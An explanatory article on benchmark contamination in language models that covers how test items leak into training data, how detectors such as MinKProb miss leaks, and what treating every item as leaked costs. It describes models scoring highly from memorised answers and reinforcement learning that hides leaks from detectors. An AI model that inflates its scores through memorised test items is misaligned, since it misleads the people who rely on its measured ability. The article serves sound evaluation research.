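# Treating every benchmark item as leaked: when it is justified and what it costs

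## What does it mean to treat every benchmark item as leaked?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of questions, or items, each with a reference answer. A model's score is usually the percentage of items it answers correctly. Contamination, or leakage, is the presence of a benchmark item, or a close variant of it, in a model's training data, and it tends to raise the model's score. Evaluators who want to correct for it can try to identify the leaked items and deal with only those, or they can skip the search and handle every item as though it had leaked, which is the treat-all strategy. This strategy is blunt, but evaluators can use it without knowing what a model was trained on, which outsiders can seldom find out.

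### What a leak does to a score

The 1,319 test problems in GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school arithmetic, stand in for a larger population of problems. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the score is usually used to infer the model's average performance on new instances from that population. A leak invalidates this inference because the items are no longer new to the model. An examiner who sees only the marks could not distinguish the two students in an example from *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026), who both score 92% on an exam, one by reasoning and the other with prior access to the answer key.

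Benchmark items get into training data mostly because benchmark authors publish them on the web and developers train on web text. Some items were public before they became part of a benchmark. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, come from open-source Python projects whose fixes anyone can read. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), every frontier model tested could reproduce either the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

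Benchmark items can still reach a model after developers delete exact copies from its training data. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other routes, including paraphrases, fragments of solutions, records of discussions, and samples that developers distil from other models or generate synthetically. Items appear even in the curated data of the last training stages. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found exact duplicates of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic puzzle test in a reinforcement-learning dataset for the open model Olmo 3, an error the Olmo team has since fixed.

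A language model learns by predicting how a text continues, so if its training text contains a test question followed by the answer, it can learn to produce that answer without working it out. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base a problem from HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, and let the model keep generating after its answer. The model wrote out the next four problems of the test in order, with their reference solutions, and reproduced a misspelling ("examble") from the original. Many such runs recovered 96% of HumanEval from this model, compared with 9% from DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base.

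A model can also learn a real skill from a leaked item. *Inference-Time Decontamination* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that such a model will still answer correctly when the question is altered, whereas a model that only memorised the answer may fail. The paper's method rewrites suspect items and is meant to remove only the gain from memorised answers.

### Copies, paraphrases and material from the same distribution

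*When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) distinguishes three levels of contamination. At the exact level, the training data contain a copy of the item. At the semantic level, they contain a paraphrase or other rewriting with the same meaning. At the domain level, they contain no version of the item, only material from the same distribution, such as the other half of the same benchmark. Strictly speaking, nothing has leaked in that last case, and *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* treats it separately, calling it "benchmaxxing".

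To measure the effects, Chai and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on general instructions mixed with items from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, and repeated each leaked item three times. They also fine-tuned a clean copy without the MMLU items.

| Test items | Clean copy | Contaminated copy | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leaked items themselves | 57.6% | 92.1% | 34.5 |
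| Paraphrases of the leaked items | 56.5% | 90.1% | 33.6 |
| Other MMLU items, absent from training | 54.9% | 66.9% | 12.0 |

Nearly the whole gain survived a change of wording, which suggests that paraphrasing items does little to undo a leak. Opoku and Banahene (2026) found a somewhat larger loss in *CleanScore*. When they leaked GSM8K items to four models, accuracy rose by 25 points on the leaked wording and by 19 on paraphrases the models had never trained on. Training on paraphrases can also raise scores on the original wording. Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model with only 13 billion parameters could reach 85.9% on MMLU after training on rephrased test items, and that filters based on shared strings of words missed those rephrasings.

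The assumption that every item leaked is more or less plausible depending on where one draws the line between a paraphrase and material from the same distribution, and that line is not sharp. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training example as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. By that definition, the Olmo 3 training data contain duplicates of 76% of the CodeForces programming problems and of every item in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises. One of their pairs matches an MBPP task, flattening a nested list, with a documented function in the training data that does the same thing. But programmers often flatten lists, and that function would probably be there if MBPP had never existed. Angulo and colleagues propose a narrower test, under which an exposure counts only if keeping the benchmark private would have prevented it. The assumption is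 therefore true of MBPP and Olmo 3 under the broad definition, but may be far from true under the narrow one.

### Detectors and their two errors

A detector is any procedure that labels each item as leaked or clean for a given model. An evaluator who has the training data can search it for text that overlaps with the item, but otherwise has to work from the model's behaviour. Zhu and colleagues used MinKProb, which takes the probability the model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word) in the item. It averages the K lowest probabilities and flags the item if that average exceeds a threshold. The reasoning is that a model assigns few very low probabilities to text it trained on.

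A detector can miss a leaked item or raise a false alarm by flagging a clean one. The detection rate $t$ is the share of leaked items it flags, and the false alarm rate $f$ is the share of clean items it flags. The miss rate is $1-t$. The table below uses a benchmark of 100 items, 40 of them leaked, and a detector with $t = 80\%$ and $f = 30\%$, which is about what Zhu and colleagues observed for MinKProb on a sample of MMLU. The right-hand columns show a detector that flags everything.

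| | Ordinary detector: flagged | Ordinary detector: passed | Flag everything: flagged | Flag everything: passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 leaked items | 32 | 8 (misses) | 40 | 0 |
| 60 clean items | 18 (false alarms) | 42 | 60 (false alarms) | 0 |

Lowering the MinKProb threshold correctly flags more of the leaked items but also wrongly flags more of the clean ones. At a threshold of zero, MinKProb flags every item.

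### Drop, rewrite or intervene

An evaluator who suspects that an item has leaked can drop it, rewrite it, or keep it unchanged and interfere with the model while it answers.

Dropping is the simplest, and its weakness lies in the misses. Let $p$ be the leaked share of the benchmark, $A$ the model's clean accuracy (the score it would have had without any leak) and $g$ the inflation, meaning the points that a leak adds on a leaked item. Assume that leaked and clean items are equally hard to begin with, and that the detector's errors fall at random within each group. A formula that Chai and colleagues derive for the score on the remaining items then reduces to

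$$A + g \cdot \frac{p(1-t)}{p(1-t) + (1-p)(1-f)}.$$

The fraction is the share of leaked items among those the detector passed. In the example above it is 8 out of 50. Chai and colleagues use a clean accuracy of 50% and an inflation of 40 points on leaked items in a simulation. With those values, the uncorrected score is 66%, and dropping the flagged items lowers it to 56.4%, which is still 6.4 points too high. The 50 remaining items may also differ from the original 100, so a score on them may not be comparable with older results.

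Rewriting changes an item's wording or setting but keeps what it tests. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 move each GSM8K problem into a new setting, such as one with candies instead of eggs, while keeping the same numbers and steps. For MMLU, they only replaced words with synonyms, since any larger change to a factual question means checking the facts again. In detector-gated rewriting, the evaluator rewrites only the items that a detector flags.

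Intervention leaves the item's text unchanged. Chai and colleagues compare several forms. A method called TED samples the model's answer repeatedly and uses the samples to approximate the answers an uncontaminated model would give. Others need access to the model's internals. One compares the model with a reference model to find "shortcut neurons" that drive memorised answers, then overwrites their activity. Another bypasses the attention mechanism in the model's deeper layers, which combines information from different words. Chai and colleagues' own method, DeconIEP, adds a small bounded disturbance to the numerical vectors that represent the question's words. It trains a generator to produce disturbances that bring the model's output closer to that of a less contaminated model.

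### The detector that flags everything

In these terms, the treat-all strategy is the detector with $t = 1$ and $f = 1$, which has no misses and the most false alarms possible. Zhu and colleagues tested it alongside MinKProb under the name "All", and described it as a detector that flags all inputs as leaked. An evaluator can adopt it without believing that every item leaked, either because they think a miss is worse than a false alarm or because they distrust the available detectors. Zhu and colleagues wanted to keep a detector, partly because rewriting everything is expensive and partly because without one they could not distinguish a mildly contaminated model from one trained so heavily on similar material that even the rewritten items were familiar. Both models' scores would change little when the items were rewritten.

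The strategy cannot work by dropping items. With $t = f = 1$, no items remain to score, and the fraction in the formula becomes zero over zero. A variant in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, the "Anti-Hack" score, also fails. It keeps leaked items in the total and marks them all wrong, so every model would score zero if every item were flagged. On HumanEval, this scoring took ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base from 100% to 3.66%.

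OpenAI's researchers came close to treating every benchmark item as leaked when they evaluated GPT-3 in 2020. A bug had left some benchmark text in the training data, and retraining the model would have been too expensive. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that they deliberately over-flagged, marking as potentially leaked any test item that shared a run of roughly thirteen words with the training data, so that they could be confident the remaining items were clean. On three reading-comprehension benchmarks, this rule flagged more than 90% of the items. For one of them, QuAC, it left 38 questions out of 7,353, and GPT-3 scored 54.1 out of 100 on those 38, compared with 44.3 on the whole set. The overlaps that the researchers checked by hand were false alarms, because the training data contained the source passages but not the questions and answers. For several language-modelling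 benchmarks, they could not extract a reliable clean subset and reported no result.

An evaluator who flags every item and can't drop them must rewrite them all, intervene on them all, or retire the benchmark. OpenAI chose to retire SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, when it stopped reporting scores on it and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. Leakage was only part of the reason, since an audit had also found faulty tests in many of the tasks. The decision covered all 500 tasks, although the evidence of leakage concerned particular ones.

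Rewriting or intervening on every item is more common than the literature's vocabulary suggests, because a method without a detector for leaked items treats them all as leaked by default. *CLEAN-EVAL* (2023), for example, paraphrases benchmark items, translates them into other languages and back, and keeps a version with different wording but the same meaning. Its "semantic detector" checks whether a rewrite kept the item's meaning. No step checks whether the model under test had trained on the item, and the paper never states the implied assumption that every item is leaked. DeconIEP also perturbs the input on every question, leaked or clean. Zhu and colleagues stated the assumption and compared it with a real detector on the same model and items, so their results quantify the difference.

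## How much more does it lower scores than a detector does?

In November 2024, Zhu and colleagues reported that rewriting every item in a sample of leaked MMLU questions lowered Llama-2-7B's score by 26.2 points. Rewriting only the items flagged by the detector MinKProb lowered it by 16.6 points. On leaked GSM8K items, the drops were 11.3 and 9.2 points. Llama-2-7B was released in 2023 and is far weaker than current models, and the study tested only two others, both small. Some of each drop may also come from damage that the rewriting did to the questions, which is hard to separate from the loss of memorised answers.

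### How ITD works

The method, Inference-Time Decontamination (ITD), has three stages: detection, rewriting and a second round of detection. The first stage uses MinKProb, the average of an item's $K$ lowest token probabilities:

$$\text{MinKProb}(X) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} P(x_{i_j})$$

Here $X$ is the item's text, $x_{i_j}$ is its $j$-th least probable token, and the threshold for flagging is $\epsilon$.

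Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) defined the measure slightly differently in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. They averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of the least probable 20% of tokens, which gives a single very improbable token much more weight. For two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.001, the plain average is 0.25, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 0.022. Zhu and colleagues write the formula with plain probabilities and set $K$ at 20. Their thresholds are consistent with that formula, since they are all positive and an average of logarithms would be negative.

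The threshold $\epsilon$ differs by model and benchmark. To set it, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite a sample of test items several times, trained the model on half of the rewrites, and chose the value that best separated the two halves. On GSM8K this gave 0.56 for Llama-2, 0.47 for Phi-3-mini and 0.32 for Mistral-7B. The MMLU thresholds were lower, between 0.23 and 0.28. The detector uses only the question, without the worked examples that evaluators usually put before it, because those examples circulate so widely that they could make an unleaked question look familiar.

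In the second stage, GPT-4 rewrites the flagged items, giving each GSM8K problem a new setting with the same numbers. For example, one original problem begins "A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber and half that much white fiber" and asks for the total number of bolts. GPT-4's version, which has the same answer of 3, begins "A pizza recipe requires 2 cups of flour and half that amount of water" and asks for the total number of cups.

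The changes to MMLU items are smaller. GPT-4 reworded "Boiling and freezing occur when water is subjected to" as "Water boils and freezes under what conditions?" and reworded the four options in the same way. Its instructions were to avoid uncommon words and leave mathematical expressions unchanged.

The third stage, which Zhu and colleagues call "Assurance", runs MinKProb on the rewritten item. If the new version still exceeds the threshold, GPT-4 rewrites it again, up to three times. Each rewrite starts from the previous version instead of the original.

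### What changes when "All" replaces the detector

When "All" is applied to the third stage, it flags every rewrite as well as every original item. No item can pass, so the process stops only when it reaches the limit of three rewrites. Zhu and colleagues do not say this explicitly, but their estimate of roughly 300% more overhead is consistent with it.

The two settings also differ in how many times they rewrite an item. With MinKProb, an item that passes after one rewrite keeps that version, whereas with "All" it goes through two more, so an error in an early version can carry over into the later ones. In one of the paper's examples, the original problem gives each of 20 chickens three cups of feed a day, with 15 cups for the flock in the morning and 25 in the afternoon, and asks how much is left for the last meal. The answer is 20 cups, because the flock needs 60 in total. The first rewrite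 drops the word "each", so a woman prepares three litres of food a day for all her butterflies, but they eat 15 litres in the morning, which makes no sense. The second and third rewrites have the same fault, and the reference answer is still 20.

A model could fail the parakeet problem without having memorised the chicken problem. It could also get it right by guessing what the writer meant or by recognising the numbers.

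### The planted leak

To test ITD on items known to have leaked, Zhu and colleagues leaked some themselves. They split each benchmark's test items into two halves on which Llama-2-7B scored equally well, about 12.6% on GSM8K and 45.9% on MMLU. They then trained the model on one half, including the worked solutions to the GSM8K problems. To limit the cost of GPT-4, they rewrote only a sample of 850 items from the leaked half of MMLU, 50 from each of 17 subject categories.

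| | GSM8K | MMLU sample |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked items, original wording | 40.1% | 87.5% |
| Leaked items, MinKProb chooses what to rewrite | 30.9% | 70.9% |
| Leaked items, everything rewritten | 28.8% | 61.3% |
| Unseen items, original wording | 18.6% | 53.6% |

The paper's abstract says ITD lowered scores by 22.9% on GSM8K and 19.0% on MMLU. These percentages are relative to the original score, so the 22.9% on GSM8K is a fall of 9.2 points from 40.1. "All" lowered scores by a similar percentage on both benchmarks, 28.2% on GSM8K and 29.9% on MMLU, but the falls in points were 11.3 and 26.2.

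A better measure is the share of the inflation that each setting removed. The unseen items are the clean reference because they show how the same model performs, after the same training, on questions that were not in its training data. On GSM8K, the inflation was 40.1 − 18.6 = 21.5 points. Rewriting the flagged items removed 43% of it, and rewriting everything removed 53%. On MMLU, the inflation was 33.9 points, of which rewriting the flagged items removed 49% and rewriting everything removed 77%.

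These shares depend on which scores are used as the reference. Training on the leaked half also raised scores on the unseen half, by 6.0 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MMLU, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to general skills such as reasoning in steps. If that gain is also counted as contamination, the reference becomes Llama-2 without this training, and the shares for "All" drop to 41% and 63%.

The GSM8K results also show where the remaining inflation was. MinKProb flagged 62.7% of the leaked problems, and the model had scored 51.3% on these. Its overall score was 40.1%, so it must have scored about 21% on the problems that passed, close to its 18.6% on unseen problems. The model had therefore gained little from most of the problems the detector missed. After rewriting, the flagged problems still scored about 37%. If the two groups were equally hard, about 11 of the 12.3 points of remaining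 inflation came from problems that GPT-4 had already rewritten, and only about one point came from those the detector missed. MinKProb flagged just 0.3% of the problems after the rewriting, but the model still did much better on the rest than on unseen problems.

On MMLU, rewriting everything made a much larger difference, and the leaked items that the detector missed cannot easily explain all of it. MinKProb missed 20.6% of the leaked items. If "All" lowered scores on the flagged items only as much as the detector run did, the missed items must account for the whole extra fall of 9.6 points, so their average score must have fallen by 47 points. Starting from the overall score of 87.5%, they would have ended at about 41%, well below the 53.6% on unseen items. The missed items may have been harder than the rest, but it is also likely that scores on the flagged items fell further under "All",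 because GPT-4 rewrote many of them more often.

Another reason to doubt that lost memory explains the whole 26.2-point fall is that studies of paraphrased items differ. When Chai and colleagues leaked MMLU items to Llama 3, nearly all of the gain carried over to paraphrases. Zhu and colleagues also changed only the wording of MMLU items, but three-quarters of the gain disappeared. The models and training differed, so the results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, part of the larger fall may have occurred because successive rewrites changed what the questions asked.

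### Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B

Zhu and colleagues then applied both settings to the released versions of two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B. They did not know which items, if any, had leaked to either model. The last two columns give the fall in points.

| | Flagged by MinKProb | Original score | MinKProb | All | Fall, MinKProb | Fall, All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
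| GSM8K, Phi-3-mini | 52.8% | 79.8% | 75.6% | 73.0% | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K, Mistral-7B | 0.1% | 41.7% | 41.4% | 39.7% | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| MMLU sample, Phi-3-mini | 53.2% | 73.3% | 68.4% | 61.8% | 4.9 | 11.5 |
| MMLU sample, Mistral-7B | 53.4% | 76.8% | 74.0% | 66.7% | 2.8 | 10.1 |

"All" lowered the score further in every row. The ratio is most striking for Mistral on GSM8K, where the fall was almost seven times as large as with the detector, but there the detector, MinKProb, flagged only one problem (0.1% of 1,319). Rewriting one problem can change the score by at most 0.08 points, and the reported fall of 0.3 points with the detector corresponds to about four problems. At least three of those answers must have changed for some other reason, such as small differences between runs. The detector effectively made no correction, so this row compares leaving the benchmark alone with rewriting all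 of it.

Zhu and colleagues suspected that the detector had failed here, since it had missed more than a third of the leaked GSM8K problems in the experiment with planted leaks. They took the 2.0-point fall as a guide to the most that decontamination could correct. However, the numbers would be the same if Mistral had not trained on any leaked problems and the rewritten ones were slightly harder.

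### Mistral's implausible MMLU score

The original score in the last row, 76.8%, is very high for Mistral-7B. *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced the model, reported 60.1% on MMLU. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Technical Report* (2024) gave Mistral 61.7% and Phi-3-mini 68.8%, using the same procedure for every model. Zhu and colleagues instead scored Mistral higher than Phi-3-mini.

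An unusually easy sample does not explain this. The untrained Llama-2 scored 45.7% on the same 850 items, almost exactly its score on the whole benchmark. Phi-3-mini scored only 4.5 points above Microsoft's figure for it, while Mistral scored about 15 points above Microsoft's figure. Mistral's GSM8K score looks normal by comparison, at 41.7% against Microsoft's 46.4%.

The cause could be a copying error, a difference in how the evaluation ran, or a mix-up between models. Zhu and colleagues mention training "other models" besides Llama-2 for two epochs, probably to set the detection thresholds. If they trained a copy of Mistral on MMLU items and tested it by mistake, it would score too high, but nothing in the paper confirms this. Mistral's score after every item had gone through GPT-4, 66.7%, was still well above its published score on the original questions, so the Mistral row for MMLU is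 poor evidence about the released model.

### How large is the sampling error?

A score would vary somewhat if the benchmark's authors had drawn a different set of equally suitable questions. For a score $A$ on $N$ items, the standard error of this variation is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)}{N}}.$$

The standard error of a score on the 1,319 GSM8K problems is 1.4 points for Mistral and 1.1 for Phi-3-mini. On the 850 MMLU items, it is about 1.5 points for both models. The 95% margin of error is roughly twice the standard error.

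The relevant error is that of the difference between two scores on matched items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared many pairs of models on the same questions and found that the standard error of the difference is usually about the same as that of a single score. One model answering two versions of each question should be more consistent than two models, so this rule probably overstates the error here.

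By Wang's rule, Mistral's 2.0-point fall on GSM8K is about 1.5 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. A firmer answer would require knowing how many answers went from right to wrong and how many went from wrong to right. *Adding Error Bars to Evals (2024)* recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison, but Zhu and colleagues report only totals. The fall would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if Mistral's result changed on fewer than about 14% of the problems.

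The gap between the two settings is also uncertain on GSM8K. In the planted experiment, it was 2.1 points on about 660 leaked problems, with a standard error of around 1.8. For Phi-3-mini, it was 2.6 points, or about two standard errors. On MMLU, the gaps of 6.6 to 9.6 points are at least four standard errors, far too large to be due to sampling error. These standard errors don't include the randomness in GPT-4's rewriting. Zhu and colleagues reused one saved set of rewrites, and another set would have given somewhat different scores.

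### Memory or changed wording?

Even a fall that is clearly real may have two causes. Let $p$ again be the leaked share of the benchmark and $g$ the inflation on a leaked item. Call the share of that inflation that rewriting removes $r$, and the points that the new wording alone takes off an item $d$. If the new wording has the same effect on leaked and clean items, then rewriting everything lowers the score by

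$$p \cdot g \cdot r + d.$$

In the planted experiment, $p$ was 1 because every tested item had leaked, and the unseen items gave an estimate of $g$. Zhu and colleagues also checked the effect of the wording by giving rewritten items to the untrained Llama-2. Its scores barely changed, but these were the rewrites from the MinKProb run, not the "All" run.

For a released model, all four quantities are unknown. Mistral's 2.0-point drop on GSM8K would result if 20% of the problems had leaked, leakage had raised accuracy on those problems by 20 points, rewriting removed half of that gain, and the new wording had no effect. It would also result if nothing had leaked and the new wording lowered the score by 2.0 points. The run with MinKProb does not show which explanation is correct, because its result depends on the detector's error rates for that model, which are also unknown.

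Phi-3-mini's MMLU scores suggest that memorisation was not the only cause of the drop. In the MinKProb run, scores on the flagged items fell by an average of 9.2 points. Treating every item as leaked ("All") lowered the overall score by another 6.6 points. If the flagged items contributed nothing to this extra fall, scores on the unflagged items must have fallen by 14 points on average. If memorisation were the main cause, a useful detector should have flagged the items with the larger drop. Either MinKProb was poor at finding memorised items, or the new wording and the additional rewrites lowered the score by themselves.

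*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) provides an outside comparison for GSM8K. Zhang and colleagues had people write 1,205 problems, called GSM1k, that match GSM8K in the number of steps and the size of the answers. The problems were new and unpublished, so no model could have memorised them. Zhang and colleagues tested the models with two prompts, one containing the eight worked examples that Zhu and colleagues used.

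| Fall from GSM8K, in points | Mistral-7B | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| New problems, eight-example prompt | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| New problems, standard prompt | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| ITD with MinKProb | 0.3 | 4.2 |
| ITD with "All" | 2.0 | 6.8 |

For Mistral, the fall with "All" lies between the two results on new problems, though neither of those is clearly different from zero. For Phi-3-mini, it is about twice the larger of them. Memory alone doesn't easily explain this, because new problems remove every advantage of having seen the old ones, while ITD keeps the numbers and the steps. The most natural explanation is that some of GPT-4's rewrites were faulty or harder than the originals. However, the gap of 3.3 points is less than two standard errors. The new problems may also have been slightly easier than GSM8K, since human solvers got through an average of 4.36 of them in 15 minutes, compared with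 4.07 of the originals. If so, the fall on new problems understates Phi-3-mini's inflation.

### Would newer models show the same difference?

Chai and colleagues tested ITD again in 2026 by training more recent models on MMLU items. When each leaked item was repeated three times in training, the method had much less effect than in 2024.

| Leaked MMLU items | Clean copy | Contaminated copy | After ITD | Share of inflation removed |
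|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | 45.1% | 89.2% | 88.6% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5 | 67.0% | 90.5% | 89.8% | 3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 57.6% | 92.1% | 88.6% | 10% |

With five repetitions, ITD lowered Llama 3's score from 99.2% to 82.4% and removed 40% of the inflation, which is close to what Zhu and colleagues found. With the same number of repetitions, it lowered Mistral's score only from 99.5% to 99.4%.

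Some of these results may have occurred because the detector flagged hardly anything. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Mistral's scores before and after ITD were identical to three decimal places in all nine comparisons. That would be very unlikely if GPT-4, or any other model, had rewritten a substantial part of the items. Chai and colleagues do not state which detector or threshold they used, or how many rewrites they allowed. Their results show that ITD can fail badly on newer models, but not how "All" would have performed, because "All" does not depend on a detector.

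How much a score needs correcting also depends on how good the model was before the leak. The untrained Llama-2 solved about one GSM8K problem in eight, so memorised answers could raise its score a lot. A model that would score 93% without a leak can gain at most 7 points from one. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o scored 93.1% on GSM8K and 92.9% on the new problems, so there was almost nothing to correct in 2024. When a benchmark is this easy for a strong model, even a small effect from changing the wording could be larger than the inflation that "All" is supposed to remove.

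## How often do detectors miss leaked items?

When Zhu and colleagues planted leaks in Llama-2-7B, MinKProb missed 37% of the leaked GSM8K problems and 21% of the leaked MMLU items. The test favoured the detector, because the researchers had tuned its threshold on similar planted leaks and did not train the model further afterwards. An evaluator of a released model has neither advantage. They cannot measure the miss rate without knowing which items leaked, and the developer may have kept training the model long after the leak. A pass from a detector is therefore weak evidence that an item is clean, which is the case for treating every item as leaked.

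### Reinforcement learning can hide a leak

Reasoning models reason at length in writing before they answer. Developers usually train them first on worked solutions (supervised fine-tuning) and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for solving problems correctly. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, tested how reinforcement learning affects ten detectors. They split each of six mathematics and science benchmarks in half and added one half, with solutions from a stronger model, to the fine-tuning data of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The leak raised the average score from 38.4% to 47.2%.

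They measured each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen leaked item as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. The last column of the table comes from a separate experiment, in which they took four finished reasoning models and trained them further on the leaked items as a final stage.

| Detector | Evidence it uses | Before reinforcement learning | After | Leak in the final stage |
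|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | Reference model | 89.1% | 80.1% | 60.4% |
| Loss | Token probabilities | 75.5% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Min-K% | Token probabilities | 75.0% | 61.3% | 58.1% |
| Max-K% | Token probabilities | 69.8% | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Ref | Reference model | 65.5% | 58.1% | 51.2% |
| CDD | Generated text | 55.8% | 55.3% | 52.0% |
| Zlib | Token probabilities | 53.4% | 48.1% | 49.9% |
| Verbatim | Generated text | 52.8% | 52.2% | 53.1% |
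| Neighbor | Altered versions of the text | 50.7% | 50.4% | 49.5% |
| Min-K%++ | Token probabilities | 49.6% | 43.6% | 56.3% |

Half of the detectors performed close to chance even before reinforcement learning. Min-K%, the measure by Shi and colleagues that MinKProb adapts, was one of the better ones. LiRA did best, but it requires access to the training data distribution, which outsiders rarely have.

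One can roughly estimate a miss rate from an AUROC by assuming that the scores of leaked and clean items follow bell curves of equal width. If the evaluator accepts false alarms on 10% of clean items, the Loss detector would miss about 62% of leaked items before reinforcement learning and 81% after it. LiRA's miss rate would rise from 32% to 53%. Flagging 10% of items at random would miss 90% of leaked items.

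The leak still raised the model's score after reinforcement learning on clean questions. The model scored 45.6%, compared with 40.5% for one that had the same reinforcement learning but no leak, so more than half of the original 8.8-point inflation remained. Further supervised fine-tuning on clean data did not hide the leak, so extra training alone does not explain how it was hidden.

Wang and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a common safeguard in reinforcement learning that limits how far any one answer can change the model. Their training method, GRPO, lowered the Loss detector's AUROC to 61.3% with clipping but left it at about 73% without. They argue that correct answers to unseen questions include more unusual ones, and that clipping cuts off the influence of those answers. Typical answers then dominate training, and the model's confidence on unseen questions catches up with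 its confidence on leaked ones. Their proof relies on simplifying assumptions, but clipping made the same difference with a second algorithm. After 156 training steps, far fewer than some developers use, the Loss, Min-K% and Max-K% detectors all had AUROCs near 50%.

The leaks in the final stage were even harder to detect, although they raised the four models' average scores by 2.7 to 11.8 points. The models' confidence rose about as much on the unseen half of each benchmark as on the leaked half, so there was little difference for the detectors to pick up.

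This result also counts against rewriting items. If a model has learned to handle a whole type of question, that may help it as much on a reworded item as on the original. Wang and colleagues conclude that neither minor changes to a benchmark nor detectors based only on token probabilities are adequate for reasoning models. Their study is therefore stronger evidence against relying on a detector than for rewriting every item.

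Detectors may also miss a leak when developers fine-tune a model on another model's output. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) examines a test that gives a model the first part of a problem and checks whether it can reproduce the rest. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had completed 54.6% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, word for word in an earlier study. A DeepSeek model fine-tuned from it completed only 2.6%. The fine-tuned model may still benefit from the leak without remembering the wording, though Anand does not treat this as proven.

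The same test can raise false alarms. Seven models were tested on problems from a 2026 contest held after all seven models had been released. Given 80% of each problem's text, they exactly completed an average of 6.2% of the problems. Many of these problems end in a short, predictable request such as "Find m+n". Given 60% of the text or less, the models completed none.

### An audit of 25 models

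An evaluator can pool evidence from a whole dataset to judge whether a model trained on it, rather than judging items one at a time. Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026), in *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, tested three such methods on 25 models with up to 27 billion parameters. When they knew what the model had trained on, 201 of 335 verdicts (60%) were correct.

LLM Dataset Inference compares the suspect dataset with one that the model is known not to have seen. It combines several measures of how familiar each text is to the model, then tests whether the suspect texts are more familiar on average. Post-Hoc Dataset Inference is for cases where no unseen dataset is available, and trains a generator to write an imitation of one. CoDeC puts another item from the same dataset before each item it scores, and checks how the model's confidence changes. An extra example usually raises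 confidence on unfamiliar data, so a drop suggests that the model was trained on the dataset.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 73% |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 53% |
| CoDeC (inconclusive results count as wrong) | 71 of 144 | 49% |

One of the two causes of failure that Zarzecki and colleagues identify is distribution shift, meaning that the suspect and comparison datasets differ in more than whether the model trained on them. The developers of OLMo 2 trained it on GSM8K's training problems but not on those of MMLU or DROP, a reading benchmark. LLM Dataset Inference flagged all three at every model size. The comparison texts came from each benchmark's test split, so the method may have responded to differences in difficulty or style between the training and test splits.

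The other cause is that benchmarks are tiny compared with the text collections researchers developed these methods for. With 2,000 texts per dataset, the generator in Post-Hoc Dataset Inference imitated them so poorly that a classifier could tell the imitations from real text with an AUROC of 79% to 90%, without using the audited model. That difference hid any sign of memorization, and the method missed all 16 cases in which a model had trained on the data. When the generator could learn from nearly the whole dataset, the number of correct verdicts rose from 12 to 23 out of 32.

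LLM Dataset Inference also missed many leaks in specialised models. On two medical exam benchmarks, it correctly flagged none of the test splits but missed 10 of the 14 training splits. Zarzecki and colleagues used default settings throughout, so careful tuning might improve these results, but an outside evaluator would have trouble tuning without some cases where they already know whether the data leaked.

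### How many items does it take to detect a leak?

Even a sound method will miss a leak if too few items leaked or the benchmark is too small. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, work out how large a sample is needed. They start with a detector's efficacy, which measures how far apart its scores for leaked and clean items are:

$$e = \frac{|\text{mean score of leaked items} - \text{mean score of clean items}|}{\text{standard deviation of the scores of clean items}}.$$

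If a share $p$ of the benchmark leaked, the average score over the whole benchmark moves by $p \cdot e$ standard deviations. The average of $m$ items has a random error of $1/\sqrt{m}$ standard deviations, so the leak moves it by $p \cdot e \cdot \sqrt{m}$ standard errors. Suppose the evaluator wants a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real leak. The average must then move by 1.645 + 0.842, or about 2.486, standard errors. Solving for the number of items gives

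$$m \approx \left(\frac{2.486}{p \cdot e}\right)^2.$$

With an efficacy of 0.3 and 10% of the items leaked, the evaluator needs about 6,900 items. GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so the detector would probably miss a leak of that size. If half of the items had leaked, about 275 items would be enough. On a benchmark as large as GSM8K, this detector could find a leak with 80% power only if at least about 23% of the items had leaked.

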